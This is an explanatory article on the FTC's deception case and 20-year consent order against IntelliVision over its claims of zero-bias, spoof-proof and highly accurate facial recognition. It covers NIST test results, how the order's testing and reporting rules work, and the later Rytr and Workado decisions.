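# The FTC's IntelliVision order over claims of bias-free facial recognition

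## IntelliVision's software and its advertising, 2018 to 2024

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, charged the California company IntelliVision Technologies Corp. with making false or unproven claims about its facial recognition software. According to the FTC, the company had advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, was among the most accurate on the market, and could not be tricked by any photo or video. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized a 20-year order in January 2025.

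### The company, its products and its owners

IntelliVision, of San Jose, develops video analysis software that recognises faces, counts people, reads licence plates and detects intruders. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, lists three kinds of buyer for the face recognition software: original equipment manufacturers, which build it into their own devices; large integrators, which assemble security and home-control systems from several suppliers' parts; and large end users. Most householders who used the software would have done so through a product sold under another brand.

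Two such products figure in the case. The 2GIG Edge is a home security panel. According to Biometric Update's *Face biometric disarming featured on new Nortek Control edge security and automation* (March 2021), residents who have registered their faces can disarm the alarm by looking at the panel's camera, and the face data stays on the device and is not sent over the internet. The Elan Intelligent Touch Panel is a screen for running a smart home. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Elan Reveals Facial Recognition Touch Panels, Video Doorbell With Built-In Analytics* (2019), the installer steps through a few commands, the resident stands in front of the camera, and the panel registers the face within seconds. It then sets the lights, temperature and music to suit that person whenever it recognises them. A recognition error may be more serious on the 2GIG Edge, where it may let a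 stranger switch off the burglar alarm, than on the Elan panel, where it may select the wrong playlist.

Both brands belonged to Nortek Security & Control, which bought IntelliVision in May 2018 and ran it as a wholly owned subsidiary. At the time, IntelliVision's software was in more than 4 million cameras, and its customers included Comcast, ADT, Netgear, Ring and Disney, according to AVNetwork's *Nortek Security & Control Acquires AI and Video Analytics Company Intellivision*. Nice, a maker of home and building automation equipment, acquired Nortek's business in October 2021, according to CE Pro's *Nice to Phase Out Nortek Control Brand in 2022* (2022). Nice valued the deal at $285 million. Nortek Control became Nice North America in September 2022, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Nice sunsets Nortek Control brand and name* (2022).

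The FTC's official notice of the settlement, *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), describes Nice North America as IntelliVision's parent, which was already out of date. On November 5, 2024, about a month before the FTC announced the case, IntelliVision (2024) announced that Nipun Vision Corporation, a Silicon Valley holding company, had bought it outright from Nice. Nice is therefore IntelliVision's former parent, and Nipun Vision is the current owner as far as public announcements show.

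The sale covered the corporation itself, with its customer accounts and contracts, so the FTC charged the same legal entity that had run the advertising. Krishna Khadloya, the new president and chief executive, had been vice president for development when the company launched its anti-spoofing feature in 2019. Vaidhi Nathan, who founded the company and was its chief executive when Nortek bought it, returned as investor and chairman.

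### How face verification works, and how it fails

Before software can recognise a face, it has to find one in the camera image, a step engineers call detection. Recognition starts with enrolment, when the resident stands in front of the panel and registers. A neural network converts the image into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the network on many pictures of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. Vendors boast about their training data because a network trained on few faces of some kind may be bad at telling them apart.

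When somebody later walks up to the panel, the software makes a new template and compares it with the stored one to produce a similarity score. The panel accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold that the developer or installer has set, and otherwise rejects them.

Two errors can follow. In a false match, or false positive, the software accepts two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, or false negative, it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. For a threshold *t*, the rates are:

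- false match rate at *t* = the share of comparisons between different people that score *t* or higher
- false non-match rate at *t* = the share of comparisons of a person with himself or herself that score below *t*

Raising the threshold *t* can lower the false match rate but never raise it, and can raise the false non-match rate but never lower it. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 comparisons between different people and 1,000 comparisons of people with themselves. At a threshold of 0.60, the panel wrongly accepts 100 of the first group and wrongly rejects 10 of the second, so both error rates are 1%. If the tester raises the threshold to 0.70 without changing the software, the panel wrongly accepts only 10 (0.1%) but wrongly rejects 40 (4%). An "accuracy" figure alone therefore means little, and testers usually fix the false match rate and compare false non-match rates at that setting.

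Strictly, verification compares a face with one template. A panel that serves a household may have to check several, and each extra template adds another chance of accepting a stranger by mistake. If the false match rate is *f* and the panel holds *N* templates, the chance of a wrong acceptance is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming for simplicity that the comparisons are independent. With *f* at 0.1% and five residents, that is roughly 0.5%.

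The scores can be distributed differently for different groups of people. If pictures of different women tend to score as more alike than pictures of different men, using one threshold for everybody will produce more false matches among women. Such a difference in error rates between groups is called a demographic differential. In a home, it would leave some households with a panel that is more likely to accept a stranger, or one that keeps refusing them. Elsewhere the harm can be far greater. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that resulted from face recognition errors. Most of those arrested were Black. None of these cases involves a home panel, but they help explain why a buyer might pay attention to a promise of no bias.

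Spoofing is a separate weakness, in which someone holds up a photo, plays a video or wears an imitation of a resident's face. The comparison may work perfectly, since the picture does show the resident. The defence is a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at the moment of capture. Cameras that measure depth can tell a flat print from a head. An ordinary camera cannot measure depth directly, so its software has to rely on cues such as paper texture, screen patterns or the lack of small natural movements.

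When IntelliVision announced its anti-spoofing feature on January 31, 2019, it said that 3D cameras cost too much for most applications and that its liveness test would run on regular 2D cameras (IntelliVision, 2019). Customers could choose between fast recognition and a "highly secure" setting that took slightly longer. A liveness test can wrongly accept a fake or reject a real person, and a choice of security levels is hard to reconcile with the idea that no photo or video would ever get past it.

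### What the company claimed

The FTC took the disputed claims from the company's website and its sales presentations to trade customers. The complaint gives them as follows.

| Claim | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| The software "can detect faces of all ethnicities, without racial bias" | Website | Late 2018 to early 2024 |
| "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" | Website | Late 2018 to early 2024 |
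| "No Gender/Race Bias", with datasets chosen "to ensure no built-in bias" | Website | Late 2018 to early 2024 |
| Anti-spoofing "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | Website | Since late 2018, no end date given |
| "Trained on millions of images from across the world" | Website | Since late 2018, no end date given |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Presentations to trade customers considering the technology | No dates given |

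The FTC's start date, "late 2018," is a few months after the Nortek purchase, as Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* points out. It is also slightly before the company announced the anti-spoofing feature, so either the website advertised the feature before its launch or the FTC's date is approximate.

The claims differ in scope. In two of the lines, IntelliVision promised that its software would detect faces of different ethnicities, which is the easier task of finding a face in the picture. The "zero" claim has no such limit and also covers recognition. "Millions of faces" and "millions of images" are different quantities because one person can supply many images, and the FTC later disputed the number of faces. The company attributed the claimed lack of bias to its large and varied training set. A varied training set may well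 reduce a demographic differential, but only measuring error rates can show whether it has removed one.

In March 2018, before the Nortek deal, IntelliVision announced that its software had scored over 93% on MegaFace, a public face recognition test on the scale of a million faces. The company said this placed it second in the world and first among commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision achieves 93% accuracy in Megaface face recognition challenge*. The complaint does not mention MegaFace. Even if the ranking was fair when announced, it covered only one test and could change as rivals submitted new software.

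IntelliVision's spoofing claim spread furthest. The trade site iHLS repeated it almost word for word in *Making Face Recognition Safer*. When Nortek launched the 2GIG Edge, its vice president of product management, Quinto Petrucci, told the trade press that anti-spoofing "ensures only the real live person can disarm the system". His remark suggests how a supplier's claim can reach home users who have never visited the supplier's website. The remark is not among the claims in the FTC's complaint, and the FTC did not charge Nortek or Nice.

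### When a claim breaks the law

The FTC brought the case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, so it needed no special law on AI. Samuel Levine, then head of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the FTC's announcement that AI developers "are not exempt from basic deceptive advertising principles".

Those principles come largely from two policy statements of the 1980s. The FTC's (1983) statement on deception, a letter to Congress that summarized the decided cases, set out three elements. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. Intent is not an element, so a company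 can break the law even if it sincerely believes its claims. The FTC also does not have to show that a claim actually deceived anyone.

If a company directs its advertising at a particular group, the FTC's reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of that group. The FTC gives the example of a drug advertisement to doctors, which it would judge in light of their knowledge. IntelliVision sold mainly to trade customers, but its website was open to anyone. One could argue that an engineer at a camera manufacturer would not take "zero" literally, though a technically minded buyer might reasonably think a specific statement about error or training data was based on tests. If a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

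The FTC generally does not pursue "puffing", obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, but the line can be hard to draw. In one case cited in its 1983 statement, a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", and the FTC refused to treat the phrase as harmless because it reinforced other inflated claims. "One of the highest accuracy rates on the market" sounds a little like puffing, but anyone can check it against published test results. Materiality would have been the easiest element to establish here, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about a product's safety or efficacy are material.

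An advertiser can be at fault even when nobody has shown its claim to be false, because it must already have evidence, called substantiation, when it makes a factual claim. In its statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) reasoned that every objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would rely on the advertisement less if they knew there was none. An advertiser without that basis has therefore misled buyers about its evidence, whether or not the claim is true. For example, a company that advertises equal error rates for men and women without measuring them misleads customers into thinking it has, even if the rates turn out to be equal.

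The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If the advertisement doesn't suggest a particular level of support, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. For software that disarms a burglar alarm, most of these considerations point towards proper testing. An absolute claim is even harder to support, because a few failed attempts to fool a system with a printed photo could hardly show that it "cannot be fooled".

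According to the FTC's guide for small businesses, advertisers must also have proof before an advertisement runs. Later evidence does not cure the violation, but the 1984 statement allows the FTC to consider it when deciding whether to sue, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order should be. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the FTC considers a complaint "often inappropriate". When the FTC instead charges that a claim was false, it can use a test result from any year to prove the charge.

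## The complaint of December 2024: what the FTC called false or unproven

The FTC sorted IntelliVision's claims into three counts and did not charge them all in the same way.

| Count | Claim | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| I | One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | False or misleading |
| I | Trained on millions of faces | False or misleading |
| II | Detects faces of all ethnicities without racial bias; multi-ethnic and gender datasets ensure no built-in bias; zero gender or racial bias | False or misleading, or unsubstantiated |
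| III | Anti-spoofing ensures that no photo or video can fool the system | False or misleading, or unsubstantiated |

Under Count I, the FTC would have had to prove that the claims were false or misleading. Under Counts II and III, it could also have won by showing that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence when it made the claims.

These remain allegations, because IntelliVision settled and no court tested the evidence. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law and that a proceeding would be in the public interest. All five commissioners voted to issue this one. The FTC did not need to describe an injured consumer to charge deception, and it did not describe one, so the complaint does not show how much harm, if any, IntelliVision's claims did.

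### Accuracy

Most of the FTC's evidence on accuracy came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition algorithms. NIST called the tests FRVT until 2023 and now calls them FRTE. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them unchanged on large collections of government photographs.

NIST fixes the false match rate, for example at one in a million, and ranks the algorithms by their false non-match rates at that rate. It repeats this for several kinds of photograph. Around 2020, NIST ordered its main table by combining four of these ranks, so an algorithm could not reach the top by doing well on only one kind of photograph.

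According to the complaint, IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none ranked in the top 100 by false non-match rate on December 19, 2023. The FTC did not give their ranks. Neurotechnology, another face recognition vendor, counts 451 algorithms in NIST's summary table, one per developer. In a table that long, 101st place would still be in the top quarter, though few buyers would call it one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

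IntelliVision's earlier rankings were much lower. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, listed 207 algorithms, including one that IntelliVision submitted in October 2017 and another from August 2019. The table below gives the false non-match rates of the two IntelliVision algorithms and the rank of the newer one.

| Photographs | False match rate | IntelliVision 2017 | IntelliVision 2019 | Best algorithm |
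|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 10.90% | 6.10% (165th) | 0.27% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 16.70% | 10.09% (159th) | 0.27% |
| Visa-style portraits against border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.85% | 8.05% (154th) | 0.42% |
| Less controlled "wild" photos | 1 in 10,000 | 24.45% | 7.68% (142nd) | 2.71% |

On mugshots, IntelliVision's 2019 algorithm failed to recognise the same person about once in 16 comparisons, while the best algorithm failed about once in 370. On visa photos, with the false match rate set at one in a million, IntelliVision's false non-match rate was 17.75%, which ranked 168th. The company had clearly improved since 2017, but most of its competitors were still well ahead.

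IntelliVision did somewhat better in NIST's one-to-many test, in which an algorithm searches for a face in a large database. When the FTC announced the case, Biometric Update reported that an algorithm IntelliVision submitted in 2022 ranked 74th on border photographs taken at least ten years apart and 95th on visa and kiosk images. These places were around the middle, since the ranking included over 150 algorithms in November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard*.

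At a trial, IntelliVision could have argued that the NIST results might not reflect its product's accuracy, because developers send NIST prototypes that may differ from the software they sell, and visa portraits differ from pictures taken by a panel in a hallway. The company could also have cited its second place on the MegaFace test in 2018. These objections would have mattered most under Count I, where the FTC could not win just by showing that IntelliVision lacked evidence. But the FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support the accuracy claim, and without any, the company would probably have struggled to rebut the NIST rankings.

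### Training data

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, and then used technology to make multiple variants of the same images and faces. The company may still have had millions of images, since twenty versions of one portrait per person would make two million. The complaint does not give the number of variants or explain how IntelliVision made them. (In Count I, the FTC cites paragraphs 10 to 12 as the basis for this charge, but the allegation is in paragraph 14. This looks like a drafting slip.)

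Engineers call the practice data augmentation, and there is nothing improper about it. They typically mirror, crop, blur or darken a picture, or use software to turn the head a little. Altered copies help a network recognise the same person when the light or angle changes, but the network needs pictures of more people to get better at telling people apart.

A set of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of different people, so 100,000 people form about 5 billion pairs and a million people form about 500 billion. Copying the pictures of the 100,000 people creates more image pairs but no new pairs of people.

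The shortage would be worst for small groups. If 1% of the 100,000 people came from a certain region, the network would have learned from 1,000 faces from that region, however many copies IntelliVision made. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of higher false match rates in a group. Since IntelliVision had credited its training data for the "zero" bias, an inflated number also weakened the bias claim. The complaint does not give the ethnic mix of the 100,000 people, who may have been quite varied.

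### Bias

The FTC cited NIST's demographic study to show that face recognition often works unevenly. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photos, border-crossing photos and portraits of applicants for immigration benefits. Only the mugshots came with race labels. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries where low long-distance immigration makes that proxy reasonable.

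When the same threshold was applied to everybody, as in most working systems, false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the application portraits, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, although the study did not investigate causes. Women had 2 to 5 times as many false matches as men with most algorithms. False match rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

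American Indians had the highest false match rates on US mugshots. The FTC's summary in the complaint lists them with the African and East Asian groups and compares all of them with Eastern Europeans, which combines two results from different photo collections. The error does not affect the case against IntelliVision.

But a few developers in the study, including the French company Idemia, submitted one-to-many algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives. A developer could therefore honestly advertise very small differences in at least one kind of error, if it had measured them.

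NIST's later results show very uneven progress. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the agency's 2022 follow-up found smaller differentials, though it was hard to measure how much they had shrunk. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a one-to-many test in which one algorithm produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another produced at most 3 times as many for any group. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to falsely match East Asian women. Even after a rough correction for that, the first algorithm's gap would be about 60-fold.

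For IntelliVision itself, the FTC alleged only that error rates in NIST's results "differed across different demographics, including region of birth and sex". It did not say how large the differences were, though NIST does calculate such figures. For one-to-one algorithms, NIST compares 50 groups, defined by sex, age and region of birth, and publishes the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates.

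The 2020 results table has no breakdown by group, but it shows that IntelliVision's scores depended on demographics. When Grother and colleagues set the threshold using random pairs of different people, the 2019 algorithm had a false non-match rate of 2.65% on visa photos. When they used only pairs of the same sex, age group and country of birth, they needed a stricter threshold to keep false matches at 1 in 10,000, and the false non-match rate rose to 10%. Similar people are always harder to tell apart, so this is not evidence of bias against any group. One of the best algorithms in the table, from SenseTime, had a similar fourfold rise, from 0.05% to 0.21%. But a test on random pairs can make a system look safer than it is against an intruder who resembles the resident.

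IntelliVision probably had better information than the public. Grother and colleagues noted in the 2019 study that NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms data on the demographic differentials of their software since 2017. If IntelliVision received this data too, it could have checked the figures before advertising "zero" bias, or at least before repeating the claim for five years.

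The industry usually replies that error rates can be low even when the ratio between them is large. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the example of an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. A buyer might reasonably accept that, but the argument is much less useful to a company that has promised no difference at all. The association also argues that weaker algorithms are less likely to reach commercial products, but IntelliVision's software was used in home security panels despite the company's poor results in NIST's tests.

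One of the claims in Count II is that the software can *detect* faces of all ethnicities without racial bias. NIST's recognition results provide little evidence about this claim because detection is a separate step, so the FTC's allegation that IntelliVision had no supporting tests matters more. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted for the complaint but wrote separately about how to read this count.

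### Spoofing

In the narrower Count III, the FTC accepted that IntelliVision had tested its anti-spoofing technology but alleged that the testing was not sufficient to support an unqualified claim that no photo or video could fool the system. The FTC did not describe the tests or allege that anyone had fooled the software.

A single successful attack would disprove such a claim, while no number of failed attacks can prove it. Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attacks and all of them fail. The highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

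(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 300 attacks without a success, the limit *p* is about 1%. If one attack in a hundred succeeded, a tester would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 failures in a row. The limit falls to 0.1% after about 3,000 attacks without a success and to 0.01% after about 30,000, but it never reaches zero.

Even these figures are generous, because holding up the same printed photo 300 times does not amount to 300 independent attacks. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack the tester tried, so a result for paper prints and phone screens may not hold for a large, bright tablet. IntelliVision could have supported a modest claim, such as that its software blocked all 300 attacks with specified photos and videos under specified lighting.

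The FTC added that the company had not compared how the technology performed across demographic groups. Comparing groups takes far more testing. If a tester splits 300 attacks into six groups of 50 and every attack fails, the true success rate within a group could still plausibly be as high as 6%. Performance might differ between groups because cameras in poor light can underexpose dark skin, and a liveness check on an ordinary camera relies on fine detail in the image. The check might then accept more fakes of some people's faces, or reject more of the residents themselves. To detect those wrongful rejections, a tester would also have to test live people from each group.

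## The final order of January 2025 and its standing since

On December 3, 2024, all five commissioners voted to accept the settlement provisionally, and the FTC invited public comments until January 6, 2025. It received none, and the commissioners approved the final order 5-0 again, according to the FTC. Law firms date the order differently. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) gives January 8, the date of the order itself (docket C-4809), while Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision* gives January 13, when the FTC announced it.

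The order took effect when the FTC published it, but its 20-year term runs from the date of issue, so it will expire in January 2045 at the earliest. If the government sues IntelliVision before then for breaking the order, a new 20-year term runs from the date of that lawsuit, unless the company wins.

### What IntelliVision may claim

The FTC divided the order into seven provisions. Provision I bans IntelliVision from misrepresenting, openly or by implication:

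- the accuracy or efficacy of its facial recognition technology
- how the technology performs on people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, including any claim to have reduced or eliminated such differences
- how well it detects spoofing or otherwise determines liveness

The list does not include the size of the training set, although the FTC had charged the company over its claim of "millions of faces". A false claim about training data might still violate the order if buyers would take it as a claim about accuracy, and it could violate Section 5 either way.

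Under Provision II, IntelliVision may not make claims, even true ones, about the effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias of its facial recognition, or about how well it detects spoofing, unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The testing must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated it objectively, and experts in the profession must generally accept that it gives accurate and reliable results.

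The company also has to keep records of the tests, including their dates, results and methods, the source and number of the images, and separately the source and number of the people in them. The records must show whether the testers checked liveness and how they altered any images, for example to imitate different lighting. They must also include any information the testers collected on demographics or skin tone, and anything that contradicts the results. The FTC seems to have had its allegation about altered training pictures in mind when it included image alterations, but the list covers only the images used in testing.

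The order sets no minimum amount of testing, so the amount depends on the claim. Suppose IntelliVision wants to advertise that its software falsely matches women no more than 1.5 times as often as men. If a test with the same number of comparisons for each sex produces *a* false matches among women and *b* among men, the 95% range for the true ratio is roughly

(*a*/*b*) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

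With 10 false matches in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be as high as 2.4, so the result would be too uncertain to support the claim. With 100 in each group, the upper limit falls to about 1.3, which would be precise enough. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about a million comparisons per group to see 100 false matches. About 1,400 women can form a million pairs, but pairs that share a person are not independent, so a careful tester would use more people.

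IntelliVision can rely on competent third-party testing instead of running its own, even if it cannot get all the documentation, provided that it keeps whatever is reasonably available. Without this allowance, the company might have been unable to use NIST's results, because a developer could hardly get full details of the people in NIST's government photographs. For five years after it last makes a claim, the company must also keep evidence that casts doubt on that claim, so it cannot keep only the favorable test results.

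The order defines facial recognition more broadly than the case required. The definition covers software that identifies people and software that analyses a face to infer mood, personality, attentiveness or truthfulness. The FTC did not accuse IntelliVision of making claims about the second kind, but the testing rule will apply if the company sells it. Faegre Drinker notes that the FTC used a similarly broad definition in an earlier case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and takes this as a sign that the agency is interested in face scanning beyond identification. That may be right, though the FTC adopted the definition only "for the purposes of this Order".

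### Reporting and penalties

The remaining provisions help the FTC check that IntelliVision complies.

| Provision | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| III | Send the FTC a sworn acknowledgment of the order | Within 10 days of its taking effect |
| III | Give copies to directors, officers and the managers and agents concerned, and collect signed receipts | For 20 years |
| IV | File a sworn compliance report | One year after issue, in January 2026 |
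| IV | Report relevant changes in company structure and any bankruptcy filing | Within 14 days |
| V | Create records of sales, staff, complaints, advertisements and tests | For 15 years, keeping each record for 5 |
| VI | Provide further reports or records when the FTC asks | Within 10 days of a written request |
| VII | Comply until the order expires | 20 years, or longer after a lawsuit |

Under Provision VI, FTC staff may pose as customers without telling the company. The order would also bind a future buyer of IntelliVision, because it applies to the corporation's "successors and assigns".

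If IntelliVision breaks the order, the government can ask a court for a civil penalty. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the FTC announced the settlement, and it rose to $53,088 for penalties assessed after January 17, 2025 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The maximum normally rises with inflation every year, but it did not in 2026. A government shutdown had prevented officials from producing price data for October 2025, so the White House budget director told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

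Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing failure to obey an order is a separate violation. A forbidden claim left on IntelliVision's website for 30 days could in theory cost the company about $1.6 million, although a court could set a much lower penalty.

### Is the remedy too light?

The settlement did not require IntelliVision to pay anything. The company can keep selling the software, and it does not have to delete any models, publish test results, or reach a particular level of accuracy or equality between groups. It could comply with the first two provisions by making no more claims about performance.

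The FTC had been much stricter with Rite Aid in December 2023. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees who acted on them followed customers, searched them, called the police or accused them in front of friends and family. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or asked its suppliers whether they had. Retail Dive reported that Rite Aid disputed some of the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

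Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. A federal judge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The FTC had charged Rite Aid with unfair practices because its use of the software had caused or was likely to cause harm, whereas it charged IntelliVision with deception over its claims about a product.

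This difference largely explains the milder terms. The FTC did not allege that IntelliVision had collected its training pictures improperly, so it had little reason to make the company delete them. It also did not allege that the software was too inaccurate to sell, and a ban would have punished manufacturers who were satisfied with it. The FTC did not need to decide how equal error rates should be in order to stop a company from claiming perfect equality without proof.

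The lack of a payment is easier to criticise, since IntelliVision kept whatever it earned from about five years of disputed advertising. But the FTC normally cannot get civil penalties for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744?* explains. It can seek them once a company breaks a consent order. Rite Aid also paid no fine, and an FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had "eliminated one of the commission's best tools for obtaining monetary relief".

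Companies can still agree to pay, however. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. The FTC might have been able to negotiate a payment from IntelliVision too, but proving how much customers had lost might have been difficult because the complaint described no injured consumer.

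It is harder to see why the FTC did not make IntelliVision tell its customers about the case. The FTC's 2025 settlement with Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, required that company to email eligible customers about the settlement. Workado also has to file compliance reports four years in a row, while IntelliVision only had to file one unless the FTC asks for more. A notice would have cost IntelliVision very little, and manufacturers could have used it to decide whether to retest the software or change their own advertising.

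The order is a reasonable remedy for false advertising, but it does little for people who already have the software at home. Its main value is that it would make repeating the same claims much more expensive for IntelliVision.

### What it means for other companies

The order binds only IntelliVision, its successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It is not a court precedent, so a judge in a later case would not have to follow the FTC's view of "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC Act lets the agency seek penalties from companies that knowingly repeat conduct it has already ruled deceptive, but not on the basis of a consent order like this one. A competitor that copied IntelliVision's slogan would face a new case under Section 5, and probably no fine for a first violation.

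FTC staff nevertheless used the case to advise other sellers. On the day of the settlement, the agency's business blog published *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies?*, in which Ensor (2024) told readers to stick to the facts. The post created no new duties, but it applied the FTC's existing substantiation rule to claims that a tool is "accurate and bias-free".

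Faegre Drinker expected the FTC to keep pursuing claims of error-free facial recognition under the new administration, even if it lost interest in racial bias. The firm added that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could use the FTC's work as a "roadmap". This seems plausible, because many states have their own laws against deceptive advertising, which they can enforce without the FTC's permission.

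### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr reversal

The order survived the change of president in January 2025, but that July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review covered more than a dozen final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025). Samuel Levine, who had since left the FTC, predicted "a free-for-all for the most connected companies".

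*America's AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Reed Smith, was more cautious. It noted that most of the FTC's AI cases had concerned false or deceptive claims by sellers, and that the new leadership might well agree with those cases and change nothing.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) identifies this as the first order set aside under the review. The FTC had accused Rytr in 2024 of offering a tool that customers could use to write fake reviews, and had banned it from providing any AI service for generating reviews. The commissioners had approved the case 3-2, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. By the time of the reversal, Ferguson was chairman and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. Both voted to set aside the order, and Rytr consented.

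The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejected both legal theories in the Rytr complaint. The first was that Rytr had given others the means to deceive people. The FTC recognised three situations in which a supplier can be liable on this basis:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- It supplies a product that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

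The FTC concluded that none applied to Rytr. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. On the second theory, that the service was unfair, the FTC found that the complaint had not shown that substantial injury was likely, or that any harm outweighed the benefits of a tool with legitimate uses. The commissioners reasoned that because there had been no violation, the order protected nobody and unduly burdened innovation.

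This reasoning fits IntelliVision poorly. The FTC had charged the company over its own statements to customers, so the case did not depend on what others might do with the software. A deception claim also does not require substantial injury. The Rytr order had banned a type of product, whereas IntelliVision can sell any facial recognition software as long as it describes the software honestly. Ferguson had also voted for both the complaint and the final order against IntelliVision, unlike in Rytr.

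The first of the three situations resembles IntelliVision's spoofing claim, which Nortek repeated when it launched its alarm panel. The FTC did not use this theory against IntelliVision and did not need to, but the Rytr decision leaves it available against suppliers whose misleading claims reach consumers through other companies.

The FTC also promised to continue holding companies accountable if they deceive consumers about "the capabilities of their generative AI". IntelliVision's software recognises faces and does not generate anything, so the promise does not literally cover it. But there is no obvious reason why the FTC would punish false accuracy claims about generative AI and tolerate them about other kinds.

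The most likely objection to the IntelliVision order would concern bias, but the order does not define the term or require equal results for different groups. It therefore does not conflict with Ferguson's position. Bloomberg Law reported that he shared the Trump administration's opposition to earlier efforts to address systematic biases in AI, and he had written separately in the IntelliVision case to say that he was not voting to settle what "bias" means.

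### Later cases and the order's current status

The Workado case is better evidence of how the current FTC treats claims about AI accuracy. Workado advertised that its detector was 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado also claimed to have developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing.

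Like IntelliVision, Workado allegedly exaggerated how accurate its product was and what had gone into its training, and may now advertise performance only if it has reliable evidence. The FTC gave final approval to the Workado order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The vote was 3-0 under Ferguson's chairmanship, about a month after the AI Action Plan, so the commissioners evidently did not consider such terms an undue burden on innovation.

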